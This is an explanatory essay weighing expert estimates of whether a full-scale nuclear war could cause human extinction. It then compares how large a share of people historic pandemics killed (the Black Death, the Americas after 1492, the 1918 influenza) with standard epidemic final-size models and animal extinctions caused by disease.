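The most specific estimate comes from Luke Oman, a climate scientist who helped run the 2007 simulation of a war that produced 150 Tg of soot. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a global risks researcher, asked him how likely that scenario was to kill everyone. Ladish quotes Oman's answer as "in the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000". Oman expected survivors to live mainly by fishing and by farming without much fuel or fertiliser. Two colleagues he consulted also thought the risk was very low, but gave no figures.

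Oman based his estimate on the Toba eruption, which he thought might have changed the climate about as much as the war would. Human ancestors had survived Toba and, presumably, similar eruptions before it. But recent evidence suggests that Toba's cooling was modest, at least in eastern Africa, so their survival is weak evidence that humans would survive a nuclear winter.

Oman's estimate also implies that extinction would be very unlikely even if the Southern Hemisphere fared worse than it did after Toba, which he thought had a 1 to 5 percent chance of happening. If the chance of extinction in that case were one in ten, the overall odds would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, at least ten times his higher figure.

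Alan Robock, who led the 2007 study, gave no odds of extinction. In 2010 he wrote that people in Australia and New Zealand "would have a better chance to survive". Baum (2015) reports in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter* that Robock thinks extinction is unlikely. Baum would not dismiss the possibility, but had no good answer for how likely it was.

In 2020, Ladish put the chance of human extinction below 1 percent for a war in which the major powers used their full arsenals. He thought that only the war's effects on climate were even remotely capable of killing everyone, and that the most severe nuclear winter models probably overestimated those effects.

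Brian Toon sounds much more pessimistic. In the abstract for his October 2026 lecture at CISAC, he suggests deaths could end up "approaching the population of the planet". But his figures imply several billion deaths, which could still leave a billion or more people alive, so he is not predicting extinction. Steven Starr of Physicians for Social Responsibility also expects most people to starve, but in FAS's *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* he calls it "debatable" whether everyone would die.

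### Odds over a century

Other estimates are for the chance that nuclear war will cause extinction by a certain date. They are lower than estimates that assume a nuclear war happens, because there may be no war.

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000. That figure includes permanent collapse, so his estimate for extinction alone can't be higher and is presumably lower. In a comment under Ladish's post, Shulman put the chance that nuclear weapons would directly cause extinction by 2100 well below 1 in 1,000. Researchers in an informal 2008 survey gave higher estimates, with a median of 1 percent for extinction in nuclear wars before 2100.

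The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports the largest set of estimates, which comes from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They shared their forecasts, debated them in teams and could then revise them. The institute also surveyed college graduates who did not take part.

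A catastrophe here means that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the human population below 5,000. The last column divides the risk of extinction by the risk of catastrophe.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Implied odds of extinction after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
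| 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |
| About 14 experts on existential risk in general | 7.24% | 0.7% | 1 in 10 |
| 478 college graduates | 10% | 2% | 1 in 5 |

The implied odds are rough, because each figure is a group's median and the middle forecaster may differ between the two questions. Still, the superforecasters' odds are nearly 200 times Oman's higher figure, even though a war that killed 10 percent of people might produce much less soot than the one he considered.

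The possibility of larger arsenals or deadlier weapons by 2100 may explain part of the gap. People also find it hard to judge very small probabilities. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 10 of 161 forecasters put the risk of nuclear extinction at exactly zero, which is surely too low. The forecasters disagreed most about nuclear winter. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global war would.

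### Could the survivors have died out later?

Many researchers worry more about permanent collapse than about extinction. Baum argues that scattered survivors might never rebuild a complex civilisation, which would be a permanent loss even if their descendants lived for a million years. Such a loss could be far more likely than extinction.

A collapse could still lead to extinction if the survivors failed to support themselves. In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez thought this unlikely, even after a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people and destroyed much of the infrastructure. About 800,000 people would remain, and leftover food and tools would give them time to learn to produce their own.

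Learning to live off the land might be hard. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate the same seeds as the local people but did not know how to prepare them properly. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in. Many city dwellers might therefore die without much danger to the species, as long as some farmers, fishers and foragers survived.

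A second disaster during the recovery from a nuclear war might be more likely to cause extinction than the war. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance that a natural disaster other than disease would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.0043 percent. If recovery took 300 years and the survivors were 100 times as vulnerable as people are now, their chance of dying out in such a disaster would be about 1.7 percent, much higher than Oman's odds of extinction from the war itself.

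But the hundredfold increase is only an assumption. It might be reasonable for a few thousand people on one island. Millions of farmers spread over several continents would be much harder to wipe out, and even the most pessimistic modern famine estimates leave far more survivors than that.

### A war with biological weapons

Most neutral countries would not have been bombed in a nuclear war, but a contagious disease could have spread to them. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history until the early 1990s. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on both contagious and non-contagious diseases. Shulman notes that Soviet planners wanted some of these weapons for an all-out war.

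Disease and famine would make each other worse, because hungry people resist infection poorly and sick people can't bring in a harvest. In the harsh example for New Zealand, if disease and violence killed 99 percent of the famine's survivors instead of 90 percent, 4,600 people would remain. That is just below the 5,000 that would give the species a good chance of recovery.

This is probably the most plausible way a Cold War nuclear exchange could have led to extinction, but it would still have required a disease that killed nearly everyone in every refuge. War would have stopped most flights and shipping, which would have slowed the spread. Remote countries would have had a strong reason to turn away the remaining ships and aircraft.

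### Do the peak arsenals change the answer?

None of these numerical estimates is for a war in the 1960s or 1980s. Oman's and Ladish's estimates are for arsenals of the 2000s and later, and the others cover the period up to 2100 or beyond. Ladish counted 14,000 warheads, a fifth of the number in 1986, and thought extinction might become more likely if countries built many more.

When Shulman asked about arsenals 100 times as large, Oman agreed that the damage would grow more slowly than the number of weapons. He thought the amount of soot that reached the Southern Hemisphere would matter more.

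The larger yields of the early 1960s would have increased fallout, but nowhere near enough to kill everyone. Sagan put the American and Soviet total in 1983 at about 15,000 Mt. Feld's argument would require at least ten times that, which is far more than the two countries ever had.

Smoke is the bigger uncertainty, because the harvest estimates don't cover the extra soot that a war in the 1980s might have produced. The odds of extinction were probably higher then than today, perhaps several times higher. If today's odds are 1 in 1,000, the odds in the 1980s would still have been less than 1 in 100.

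### How independent are these judgements?

The agreement among researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them worked together or drew on each other's work. Sagan co-wrote both the first nuclear winter study and the biologists' paper based on it. Toon also worked on the first study, and Oman and Robock co-wrote the 2007 paper. Ladish relied partly on an estimate that Shulman had obtained from Oman, and Shulman then commented on Ladish's post. The tournament's forecasters saw earlier estimates before making their own.

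These researchers differ more in their motives than in their sources. One team in the tournament noted that most nuclear winter research seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control. Such researchers have little reason to play down the danger, but Robock still thinks extinction is unlikely, and Martin, who also campaigned against nuclear weapons, found no good evidence for it.

What researchers know about food and refuges is consistent with a less than 1 in 100 chance that a full-scale nuclear war would cause human extinction. Nobody has the evidence to say whether it is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

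## What share of people did the worst pandemics kill?

The Black Death probably killed between a third and half of Europeans, and the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by about 90 percent in the century after 1492. Influenza killed 1 to 5 percent of the world's population between 1918 and 1920. Millions of people survived on every continent these diseases reached, and none of these pandemics seems to have killed as much as a fifth of humanity.

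### Counting deaths without death records

Few places recorded deaths systematically before the sixteenth century, so historians of earlier epidemics usually compare other counts from before and after, then work out how many deaths would explain the difference.

| Evidence | What researchers look at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rolls | Households that paid tax | They leave out the poor, and people who moved away look like deaths |
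| Manorial records | Tenants who paid rent to a lord | They list mostly better-off men, with few women and no children |
| Burials | Graves and skeletons | Many graves are lost, and they don't show how many people survived |
| Pollen | Grains from crops and trees in old mud | Farming also grows and shrinks for other reasons |
| Ancient DNA | Traces of microbes in victims' teeth | It can identify a disease but not count the dead |

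Corrections to these records can change the estimated death rate considerably. In *The Black Death*, the Norwegian historian Ole Benedictow explains how to estimate a whole population from a list of householders. Suppose a register lists 100 rural households before the plague and 50 afterwards. Censuses from Tuscany show that the average rural household shrank from 4.5 people to 4, so the population would have fallen from 450 to 200, or by 56 percent. Most registers also leave out the poorer half of the population, whose death rate was 5 to 6 percentage points higher. Including them raises the estimate by up to 3 points, so a recorded loss of 50 percent becomes nearly 60 percent.

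This is reasonable if the missing households died out. But some tenants fled, and others moved to better land that their dead neighbours had left. The longer the gap between two registers, the more people would have died or moved for ordinary reasons.

### How many Europeans did the Black Death kill?

The Black Death was an epidemic of plague, a disease that usually spreads from rats to people through flea bites. Italian merchant ships carried it from the Crimea to the Mediterranean in 1347, and by 1353 it had reached Moscow. DNA from victims' graves has confirmed that the cause was the plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*.

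Historians long believed that the Black Death killed 20 to 30 percent of Europeans, or perhaps a third. Benedictow argues that it killed 60 percent, about 50 million of Europe's 80 million people. He first based this estimate on about 190 local studies. *How Many People Died in the Black Death?* (2023), a chapter in the revised edition of his book on the subject, draws on about 300, and in it Benedictow calls 60 percent a cautious figure. He acknowledges that only rural England has enough evidence for a sound national estimate.

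Benedictow found similar death rates from Spain to England and applied them to the whole continent. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, tested whether death rates were that high everywhere. They examined pollen in 1,634 mud samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 modern countries. Growing grain took a lot of labour, so if half the population had died, cereal pollen should have declined and trees should have spread over abandoned fields.

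The team compared pollen from the century before the plague with pollen from the century after it. Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but farming held steady or expanded in much of central and eastern Europe, Ireland, Spain and Portugal. The team checked the pollen against church tax payments in Sweden and Poland, and both showed decline in Sweden and growth in Poland.

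Pollen can't give a death rate, and it might miss some deaths because survivors could have kept most of the fields in use where land had been scarce. The samples were also about 58 years apart on average, so a short decline might not show up. The team didn't have enough data from central and northern England to test Benedictow's best-documented case. But if a region had just lost 60 percent of its people and plague kept returning, its farming probably could not have expanded for a century.

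The two sides also disagree about the countryside, where at least three-quarters of Europeans lived. Benedictow thinks plague killed a larger share of people there than in towns, because the disease depended on rats and their fleas. Izdebski and colleagues suspect that crowded, dirty towns suffered more, in which case estimates based on urban records would be too high for Europe as a whole. They also point out that plague killed a far smaller share of people when it struck India and China in the late nineteenth century.

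A European death rate between a third and a half fits both kinds of evidence better than 60 percent does. Suppose plague killed 60 percent of people in the worst-hit regions and 10 percent elsewhere. If half of Europeans lived in the worst-hit regions, 35 percent of all Europeans would have died. If three-quarters lived there, about 48 percent would have died.

The table assumes that Europe had 80 million people and the world had about 400 million.

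| Share of Europeans killed | Deaths in Europe | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 million | 5% |
| 33% | 27 million | 7% |
| 50% | 40 million | 10% |
| 60% | 48 million | 12% |

Plague also killed many people in western Asia and North Africa, but Benedictow found no suitable records for estimating how many. If it reached another 40 million people there and killed 60 percent of them, the highest total in the table would rise to 72 million, or 18 percent of humanity. Its effects in the rest of Asia and in sub-Saharan Africa are even less certain. It did not reach the Americas or Australia, and according to Benedictow it also missed Iceland and Finland, which had few people and little outside contact.

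### The Americas after 1492

The collapse of the Indigenous population of the Americas is the strongest challenge to the view that natural disease has limits. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the population fell from 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600. According to the magazine Eos, about a tenth of humanity lived in the Americas in 1492, so the decline equaled about 9 percent of the world's people.

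Nobody counted the population in 1492, and estimates vary widely. Most estimates for the Caribbean island of Hispaniola rely on a report by the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas, but scholars have used it to support figures from 60,000 to 8 million. For central Mexico, two researchers estimated a population of 25.3 million from records of goods that towns gave their rulers as tribute. A later critic showed that the uncertainties in their method allowed anything from 2.2 to 28 million.

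Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for different regions and added them together in every possible combination. Half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. This range is a fair summary of what scholars have believed, but the method gives a rough guess as much weight as a careful study and separately counts several estimates based on the same unreliable witness.

The next table shows how the starting population affects the decline if 6 million people were alive in 1600.

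| Population in 1492 | Source of the estimate | Decline by 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million | Alfred Kroeber, 1939 | 29% |
| 13.4 million | Ángel Rosenblat, 1954 | 55% |
| 40 million | Colin Clark, 1967 | 85% |
| 60.5 million | Koch and colleagues, 2019 | 90% |
| 112 million | Henry Dobyns, 1966 | 95% |

The lowest estimates of the starting population are probably much too low, because they relied on colonial counts made after the first epidemics. Choosing among the other estimates changes the number of deaths far more than the percentage of people who died. Published estimates of the surviving population in the seventeenth century also vary, from 4.5 to 14.4 million. If the starting population was 60.5 million, it fell by between 76 and 93 percent.

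A population can also fall by 90 percent over a century without any single epidemic killing 90 percent of people. The decline in the Americas averaged about 2 percent a year, and some of it came from a fall in births. Koch and colleagues list at least eight major diseases that Europeans and enslaved Africans brought, including smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus. If each killed 30 percent of the people still alive and the population never recovered in between, about 6 percent would remain (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058).

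Some single outbreaks may have killed closer to 90 percent of the local population. Koch and colleagues cite estimates of 87 percent for malaria in the north-western United States in the 1830s and 90 percent for smallpox in New England in the seventeenth century. These epidemics were regional, and observers often had only a rough idea of how many people had lived there before the outbreak.

### Mexico's epidemics of 1545 and 1576

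Mexico had the deadliest epidemics on record in the Americas. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) reports that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people there in 1519 and 1520. Another disease, called cocoliztli ("pest" in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs), then killed 7 to 17 million more in two epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. Koch and colleagues cite an estimate that the 1545 epidemic killed 80 percent of the population.

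These death tolls depend on the size of the starting population, which is disputed. The lowest estimates for all of Mexico before the conquest are 4.5 to 6 million people, fewer than the two cocoliztli epidemics supposedly killed, so either those estimates are too low or the death tolls are too high.

Researchers still don't know what cocoliztli was. Acuna-Soto and colleagues think people caught it from local rodents and that it was a haemorrhagic fever, a viral disease that causes severe bleeding. If they are right, the worst epidemics in Mexico did not come from Europe. Tree rings show that both epidemics came during extreme droughts, which may have helped the disease spread.

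Ancient DNA points to a different disease, paratyphoid fever, which resembles typhoid. *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA* explains that researchers found the bacterium that causes it, a type of *Salmonella enterica*, in teeth from a Mexican cemetery linked to the 1545 epidemic. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* reports the same type in Spain a century later, which fits the idea that Europeans brought it to Mexico.

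Finding a microbe in some victims does not prove that it caused the epidemic. Many haemorrhagic fever viruses store their genes in RNA, which breaks down much faster than DNA, so a search for ancient DNA would miss them. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* still describes the cause as unknown. It adds that the disease affected Indigenous people most, then Africans, then Europeans.

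### How much did war, slavery and hunger contribute?

*The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes two rival explanations for the population collapse. The more widely accepted one, the "virgin soil" hypothesis, is that so many people died because their ancestors had never been exposed to the new diseases. The other is that disease was one cause among several, including war, killing, poor sanitation, the loss of infrastructure and falling birth rates.

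Pacific islands offer some evidence of how many people a new disease can kill without a war of conquest. Measles first reached Rotuma, a remote island north of Fiji, in 1911 and killed about 16 percent of the population, according to *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012). That is about half the 30 percent that Koch and colleagues consider typical of a new disease in the Americas, but the comparison is rough because smallpox is deadlier than measles.

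Conquest probably made each epidemic deadlier. Spanish colonists forced people to work in mines and on plantations, and moved many of them into crowded settlements. When most adults in a village fell ill at once, few people could nurse the sick or bring in the harvest. Suppose a disease would normally kill 30 percent of people, but hunger and lack of care raise this to 50 percent. After three such epidemics, 12.5 percent of people would survive instead of 34 percent.

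Conquest also prevented recovery. A population that grows by 1 percent a year can make up a 30 percent loss in about 36 years, but people who are hungry, enslaved or separated from their families have fewer children. Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to epidemics, and they are probably right. But disease alone probably wouldn't keep a population falling for a century. Nobody can say exactly how many people each cause killed, because many died from a combination.

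### Which peoples disappeared?

The Caribbean suffered some of the worst losses. Only about 22,000 Indigenous people were left there by 1570. Koch and colleagues cite a 99 percent decline, based on a starting population of 4 million. Most estimates of the starting population are between 300,000 and 500,000, which would make the decline 93 to 96 percent.

Some peoples did vanish. The Lucayans of the Bahamas, who may have numbered about 40,000, were gone within about 30 years of meeting Columbus. Disease killed many, but Spanish slavers also shipped most of the survivors to other islands. As European settlers moved in, the Beothuk of Newfoundland lost access to the coast where they fished. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died of tuberculosis in 1829. Many people in Puerto Rico, Cuba and the Dominican Republic have Taíno ancestors, although writers often describe the Taíno of the larger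 Caribbean islands as extinct.

These cases show that disease can help destroy a whole people, especially a small one that is also losing its land and freedom, but they are not evidence that disease alone can do so across a continent.

Many other groups shrank drastically and then recovered. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied 238 Indigenous populations in Brazil. All had lost many people during or soon after contact with outsiders, but most were growing again within ten years. The sample includes only populations that survived, so it can't show how many others died out.

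Genetic studies of living people have the same problem, because they leave out any population that has no descendants today. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives*, for example, uses living people's genomes to estimate when their ancestors' numbers crashed and how severely.

### The influenza pandemic of 1918

The 1918 pandemic reached most of the world within months. Governments kept far better records by then, but estimates of the death toll still differ almost sixfold.

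Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, give the lowest recent estimate, 17.4 million deaths. They used death rates from 13 countries, mostly in Europe, and from British India, which together had about a fifth of the world's population. For each place, they compared the rates in 1918 and 1919 with those in the years before and after, adjusted for war deaths, and then applied the average increase to the whole world.

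The historians Niall Johnson and Juergen Mueller, in *Updating the accounts* (2002), estimated that the 1918–1920 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million people. They warned that the true number might be up to twice as high because of missing records and wrong diagnoses. The often-quoted figure of 100 million comes from this warning, so it is an upper limit, not a count. In a world population of about 1.9 billion, tolls of 17, 50 and 100 million are 0.9, 2.6 and 5.3 percent.

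The lowest estimate, 17.4 million deaths worldwide, is hard to reconcile with studies of individual countries. *Death and the Modern Empire* (2019) cites estimates of 11 to 14 million influenza deaths in India alone. Official death records for Japan suggest a toll of at most 481,000, but *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra 2013) used population counts instead and found a loss of about 2 million people, or 3.6 to 3.7 percent of the population. If this figure and the Indian estimates are right, a world total of 17.4 million would mean that at most 4.4 million of the other 1.5 billion people died, or about 0.3 percent. The United States lost about 675,000 people, more than 0.6 percent of its population.

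Spreeuwenberg and colleagues reply that famine and other diseases caused some of India's extra deaths. Death rates there rose in every age group, while influenza in 1918 mainly raised deaths among young and middle-aged adults. They also calculate that if 100 million people had died worldwide, the average country would have suffered more than India, which most historians consider one of the worst-hit places. The true death toll was probably well above 17.4 million and well below 100 million.

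### Two Samoas

On 7 November 1918 the steamship Talune reached Western Samoa from New Zealand with sick passengers on board. Officials in Fiji had put the ship in quarantine, but those in Samoa let the passengers land. NZHistory's *Influenza in Samoa* puts the death toll at 8,500, or 22 percent of the population.

American Samoa, less than 50 kilometres away, had no deaths. The two populations shared a language and culture, and many people had relatives on both sides. McLane (2013), in *Paradise Locked*, argues that the difference came from how each colony was run. The US Navy had absolute power in American Samoa, few traders lived there to object to a quarantine, and the Navy worked with local chiefs. Islanders guarded the coast against canoes from Western Samoa, and the restrictions lasted until at least 1920.

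Influenza did not reach American Samoa until 1926. Shanks and Brundage report that at least a quarter of people fell ill but only about one in 1,000 died, perhaps because the virus was milder. Delay gave some other islands less protection. Influenza killed 8.6 percent of the people on Jaluit, in the Marshall Islands, in 1931 and about 4 percent of those on Niue in 1944. Shanks and Brundage think that people on extremely isolated islands were more vulnerable because they had met fewer infections. Isolation can therefore protect a population from one epidemic but leave it more vulnerable to a later one.

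### Recovery, and the distance from extinction

Plague kept returning to Europe after the Black Death, so the population stayed low for generations. Koch and colleagues cite an estimate of 70 to 88 million Europeans in the early sixteenth century, which suggests that recovery took about 150 years. Mexico's recovery took much longer. If Mexico had about 20 million people before the conquest, it did not reach that number again until around 1940, when most Mexicans had both Indigenous and European ancestors. Around 60 million people in the Americas now identify as Indigenous, about as many as Koch and colleagues estimate lived there in 1492.

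| Region and disease | Years | Share killed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, plague | 1347–1353 | 33–50%, or 60% according to Benedictow | About 150 years |
| Mexico, smallpox | 1519–1520 | 30–50% | No recovery before the next epidemic |
| Mexico, cocoliztli | 1545–1548 | Up to 80% | About 400 years |
| The Americas, many diseases and conquest | 1492–1600 | About 90% (net decline) | About 500 years |
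| Western Samoa, influenza | 1918 | 22% | About 10 years |
| American Samoa, influenza | 1918–1920 | 0% | – |
| The world, influenza | 1918–1920 | 1–5% | Less than 10 years |

All of these shares are far below the 99.99994 percent who would have to die to reduce today's population to 5,000. The world had roughly 600 million people in 1492, and its population would have fallen to 6,000 only after five successive losses of 90 percent with no recovery in between. Even the Americas, where new diseases arrived together with conquest and slavery, still had about 6 million Indigenous people in 1600.

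## What stops a natural disease from killing everyone?

No known natural disease has come close to both infecting almost everyone and killing almost everyone it infected. Epidemic dynamics protect people less than they first appear to, but people have other defences. The few diseases that have wiped out animal species mostly did so under conditions that don't apply to humans.

### Infecting everyone and killing everyone

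The share of a population that a disease kills is the product of two numbers:

share killed = attack rate × infection fatality rate

The attack rate is the share of people who become infected, and the infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. A disease that infected 90 percent of people and killed 90 percent of those would kill 81 percent of humanity, leaving about 1.5 billion alive. For only 5,000 people to survive, both rates would have to be at least 99.99994 percent.

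Known diseases tend not to be both extremely deadly and extremely contagious. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, but people almost never pass it on. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, but most people who catch it survive.

### How many people would escape infection?

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. If R0 is 3, each new case infects an average of only one other person once two-thirds of people have had the disease. The epidemic then starts to shrink, though it still infects many more people before it ends.

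Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, explain the standard equation for the final result, which dates from 1927. If z is the share of people who are never infected, then

z = e^(−R0(1 − z))

If a share 1 − z of people catch the disease and each of them exposes R0 others, the average person is exposed R0(1 − z) times. These exposures happen at random, so some people have several and others have none. The right-hand side of the equation is the chance of having none, which must equal z, the share of people who escape infection.

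| R0 | Share never infected | People never infected, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% | 3.3 billion |
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 56 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 360,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,400 |

Influenza in 1918 had an R0 between 1 and 2, according to *Beyond R0*. Common estimates for measles are 12 to 18. A disease with an R0 of about 14 that killed everyone it infected would leave 5,000 people alive, so the equation doesn't rule out extinction by a disease as contagious as measles. The survivors would also be scattered at random, with five or six in a city the size of London.

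The equation assumes a closed population in which everyone mixes at random and is equally likely to become infected. In reality, some people meet few others or are harder to infect, which usually leaves more people uninfected than the equation predicts.

### What if contacts continue as people die?

A less comforting assumption is that deaths slow the disease as much as immunity does. Immune people slow an epidemic by taking up some of an infected person's contacts without catching the disease, which dead people don't do.

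Diekmann, de Koeijer and Metz (1996), in *On the Final Size of Epidemics Within Herds*, worked out what happens if each survivor keeps having the same number of contacts however many others die. They had in mind seals, which lie about equally close together in large and small colonies. Their model has two equations:

s = n^(R0/(1 − f)) and n = s + f(1 − s)

Here s is the share of people never infected, n is the share left alive and f is the chance of surviving an infection. If every infection is fatal (f = 0) and R0 is above 1, an epidemic leaves nobody alive. This is true even at an R0 of 1.1, where the standard equation would leave 82 percent of people uninfected.

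A small chance of surviving infection changes the result, because at least that share of the population must then survive. With an R0 of 2 and a 10 percent chance of surviving infection, 10.6 percent of people are left, compared with 28 percent under the standard equation. With a 1 percent chance, about 81 million of today's 8 billion people would live.

Human contacts may be closer to the seal model than to the standard one. *Population models with singular equilibrium* says it is more realistic for most human diseases to assume that transmission doesn't depend on population size. Blood tests for past infections are broadly consistent with this, according to *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling*. This makes sense, since people in small towns also have families, workplaces and schools.

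But that evidence comes from places where people still live close together, so it doesn't show whether contact would continue after 99.9 percent of people had died. Transmission would probably break down before the last people died, because the last person alive in a village can't catch the disease from a neighbour. The main danger would be survivors gathering in the same few places to find food and company.

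### Isolation, resistance and fear

Both models treat humanity as a single population with no isolated groups. If one person in 100,000 lived somewhere the disease never reached, 80,000 people would survive no matter how contagious or lethal it was. Past pandemics missed some remote islands, and several Pacific island countries kept COVID-19 out until 2021 or 2022. But isolated people would have to stay isolated until the disease died out, and it might never die out if it also lived in animals.

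Inherited resistance could save as many people as isolation could. About 1 percent of people of northern European descent carry two copies of a gene variant that protects them against most strains of HIV. Nobody can be sure that some people would be similarly resistant to a new disease, but a population of 8 billion has a lot of genetic variation.

How people behave also affects how far a disease spreads. The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa had an R0 similar to that of the 1918 influenza, but it infected less than a thousandth as many people, partly because public health measures were better and people changed their behaviour. Most Ebola patients also infected nobody, while a few infected more than ten, so many chains of infection died out by chance.

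Brauer (2018), in *The Final Size of a Serious Epidemic*, argues that people's response to a serious disease can make an epidemic considerably smaller than standard models predict. This protection is weaker if people are contagious long before they feel ill. HIV, for example, had been spreading for decades by the time doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

### Do deadly diseases become milder?

A pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread. The best-known test of this idea began in 1950, when Australia released the myxoma virus to control its wild rabbits. The virus causes only a mild skin disease in its natural host, a South American relative of the rabbit, but the released strain killed an estimated 99.8 percent of the European rabbits it infected.

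Within two years, slightly milder strains had become dominant, as Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues (2012) describe in *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. These strains still killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from the rabbits' sores. Very mild strains also spread poorly, because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled them. For the next 30 years most strains killed 70 to 95 percent of laboratory rabbits. Much the same happened in Europe after a separate release in France in 1952.

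After the virus reduced wild rabbit numbers by more than 90 percent, the rabbits' resistance rose rapidly and their numbers partly recovered, according to Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023) in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that by the 1990s, most wild rabbits infected with the original strain recovered uneventfully. But some strains from that decade were as deadly to laboratory rabbits as the original, so evolution doesn't always make a disease milder.

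The rabbits' recovery is only partly reassuring for humans. Rabbits can breed before they are a year old, while a human generation takes about 25 years, so people would have to rely on resistance that some already had. Milder strains also took over only after the original had killed a huge number of rabbits. Still, if the original strain had infected 8 billion hosts and killed 99.8 percent, 16 million would have survived.

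The trade-off between killing and spreading has several exceptions:

- **Late death:** Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but usually takes about ten years, which leaves plenty of time for it to spread.
- **Spread without a mobile patient:** Cholera can spread through water and malaria through mosquitoes, even if the patient can't leave bed. Ebola can spread from a corpse.
- **Survival outside a host:** Anthrax spores can remain in soil for decades.
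- **Another host:** A pathogen that lives mainly in animals loses little by killing the people it infects.

### Diseases that wiped out animals

Disease contributed to only 31 of the 833 species extinctions recorded since 1500, or 3.7 percent. The true share may be higher, because pathogens are easy to miss and hard to look for after their host has gone extinct (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024, *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*).

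The simplest models predict that a parasite with only one host species will die out before its host does, because infections become rarer as the host population shrinks. *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (De Castro and Bolker, 2005) reviews the exceptions. The causes cited most often in studies of real populations are small population size, which leaves a species vulnerable to bad luck, and reservoirs, which are other hosts or places where the pathogen persists. Extinction is also possible if transmission depends on the share of animals infected rather than on how crowded they are, as in the seal model.

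Two native rat species on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, seem to have met the first two conditions. They were abundant in 1887, on an island of only 135 square kilometres. Black rats arrived by ship in 1899. People soon saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths, and both native species were extinct by about 1908.

Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested 21 museum specimens for trypanosomes, parasites that fleas carry and most black rats survive. They found trypanosome DNA in six specimens, including native rats, but in none of the three collected before black rats arrived. That fits the theory that disease killed the native rats, but three specimens are very few, and the parasite's presence doesn't prove that it killed them.

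Hawaii lost at least 12 species of land birds around the time that biologists first detected avian malaria there. Several other native species now survive only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for the disease to spread.

Chytridiomycosis, a skin disease that the chytrid fungus causes in amphibians, has done more damage than any other known wildlife disease. Zamudio Lab's *The Global Impact of Chytridiomycosis* (2019) summarises a study that linked the disease to declines in at least 501 species, including 90 presumed extinctions. Lambert et al. (2020) tried to recreate the study's ratings of the evidence from its published data. More than half of the ratings changed, many falling from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone.

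The original team replied that the published table held only part of their evidence, which also included 454 references and expert judgement on each species (*Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2020). The number of species affected is therefore uncertain, but both sides agree that the disease has harmed amphibians.

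The fungus avoids most of the usual limits on disease. It spreads through water, so frogs don't have to meet to infect each other. Tadpoles and more tolerant species keep it alive while vulnerable frogs die, and the amphibian trade carried it around the world. The species that suffered most tended to live in small areas.

Tasmanian devils can catch an infectious cancer that spreads when they bite each other. They keep biting during fights and mating even when few of them are left, so the disease keeps spreading as the population shrinks. Some studies predicted that the species would die out, while others predicted that it would survive at low numbers, according to *Slow-fast dynamics in a planar parasite–host model with an extinction singularity* (2026). Devils have also evolved rapidly in genes related to resistance. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, an earlier paper on the disease,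 found no known case in which a pathogen with only one host species had driven that species to extinction.

A disease can kill much of a species without having to spread first. Most saiga antelope already carry a normally harmless bacterium that, in unusually hot and humid weather, has killed up to 60 percent of the species.

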